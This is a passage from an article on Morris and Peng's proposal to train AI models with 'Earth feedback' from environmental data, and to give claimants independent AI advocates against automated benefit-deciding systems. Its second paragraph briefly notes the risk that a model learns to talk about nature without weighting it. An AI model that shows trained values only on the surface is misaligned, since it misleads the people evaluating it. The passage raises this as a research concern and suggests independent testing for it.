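Morris and Peng also want developers to train models in the interests of nature. Most current methods reward a model for answers that people prefer. Morris and Peng would add what they call Earth feedback, from sources such as environmental sensors, climate models, databases on the environmental effects of products, and Indigenous knowledge shared with the communities' consent. If a manager asked such a model for the most profitable production plan, it would also show how each possible plan would affect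 water, wildlife and the climate, and leave the choice to the manager.

Morris and Peng give no test results for this proposal, and they acknowledge two serious difficulties. Combining carbon, extinctions and fresh water into one score requires deciding how much each is worth. A model might also learn to talk about nature without giving it any weight. They suggest that an independent organisation test for this, and point to international treaties as evidence that measurable duties work better. The Montreal Protocol limited specific chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and backed the limits with trade restrictions, and atmospheric levels of the main chemicals have fallen. The Convention on Biological Diversity set twenty broader targets with no effective penalties, and by 2020 governments had not fully met any of them.

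Even when the rules are well written, an outside advocate can bring facts that the deciding system never had, such as how an illness affects one person's working day. It can also argue that the rule itself is unfair, which a system trained to follow the rule is less likely to do. If a different developer built the advocate, it may also notice some of the deciding system's mistakes. A river could benefit from such an advocate too, but a human guardian would have to instruct the advocate and decide whether to accept an offer.

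The rules could also make advocates more effective. A developer could train the system that decides claims to give a person's advocate the full file, answer the advocate's objections and wait for a human ruling before cutting off a payment. If the system failed to do so, the advocate could point to the specific duty it had breached. As long as these duties appear only in a company's own code, the company decides what happens when the system breaches them. If a legislature put them into law, the claimant could take the agency to court.
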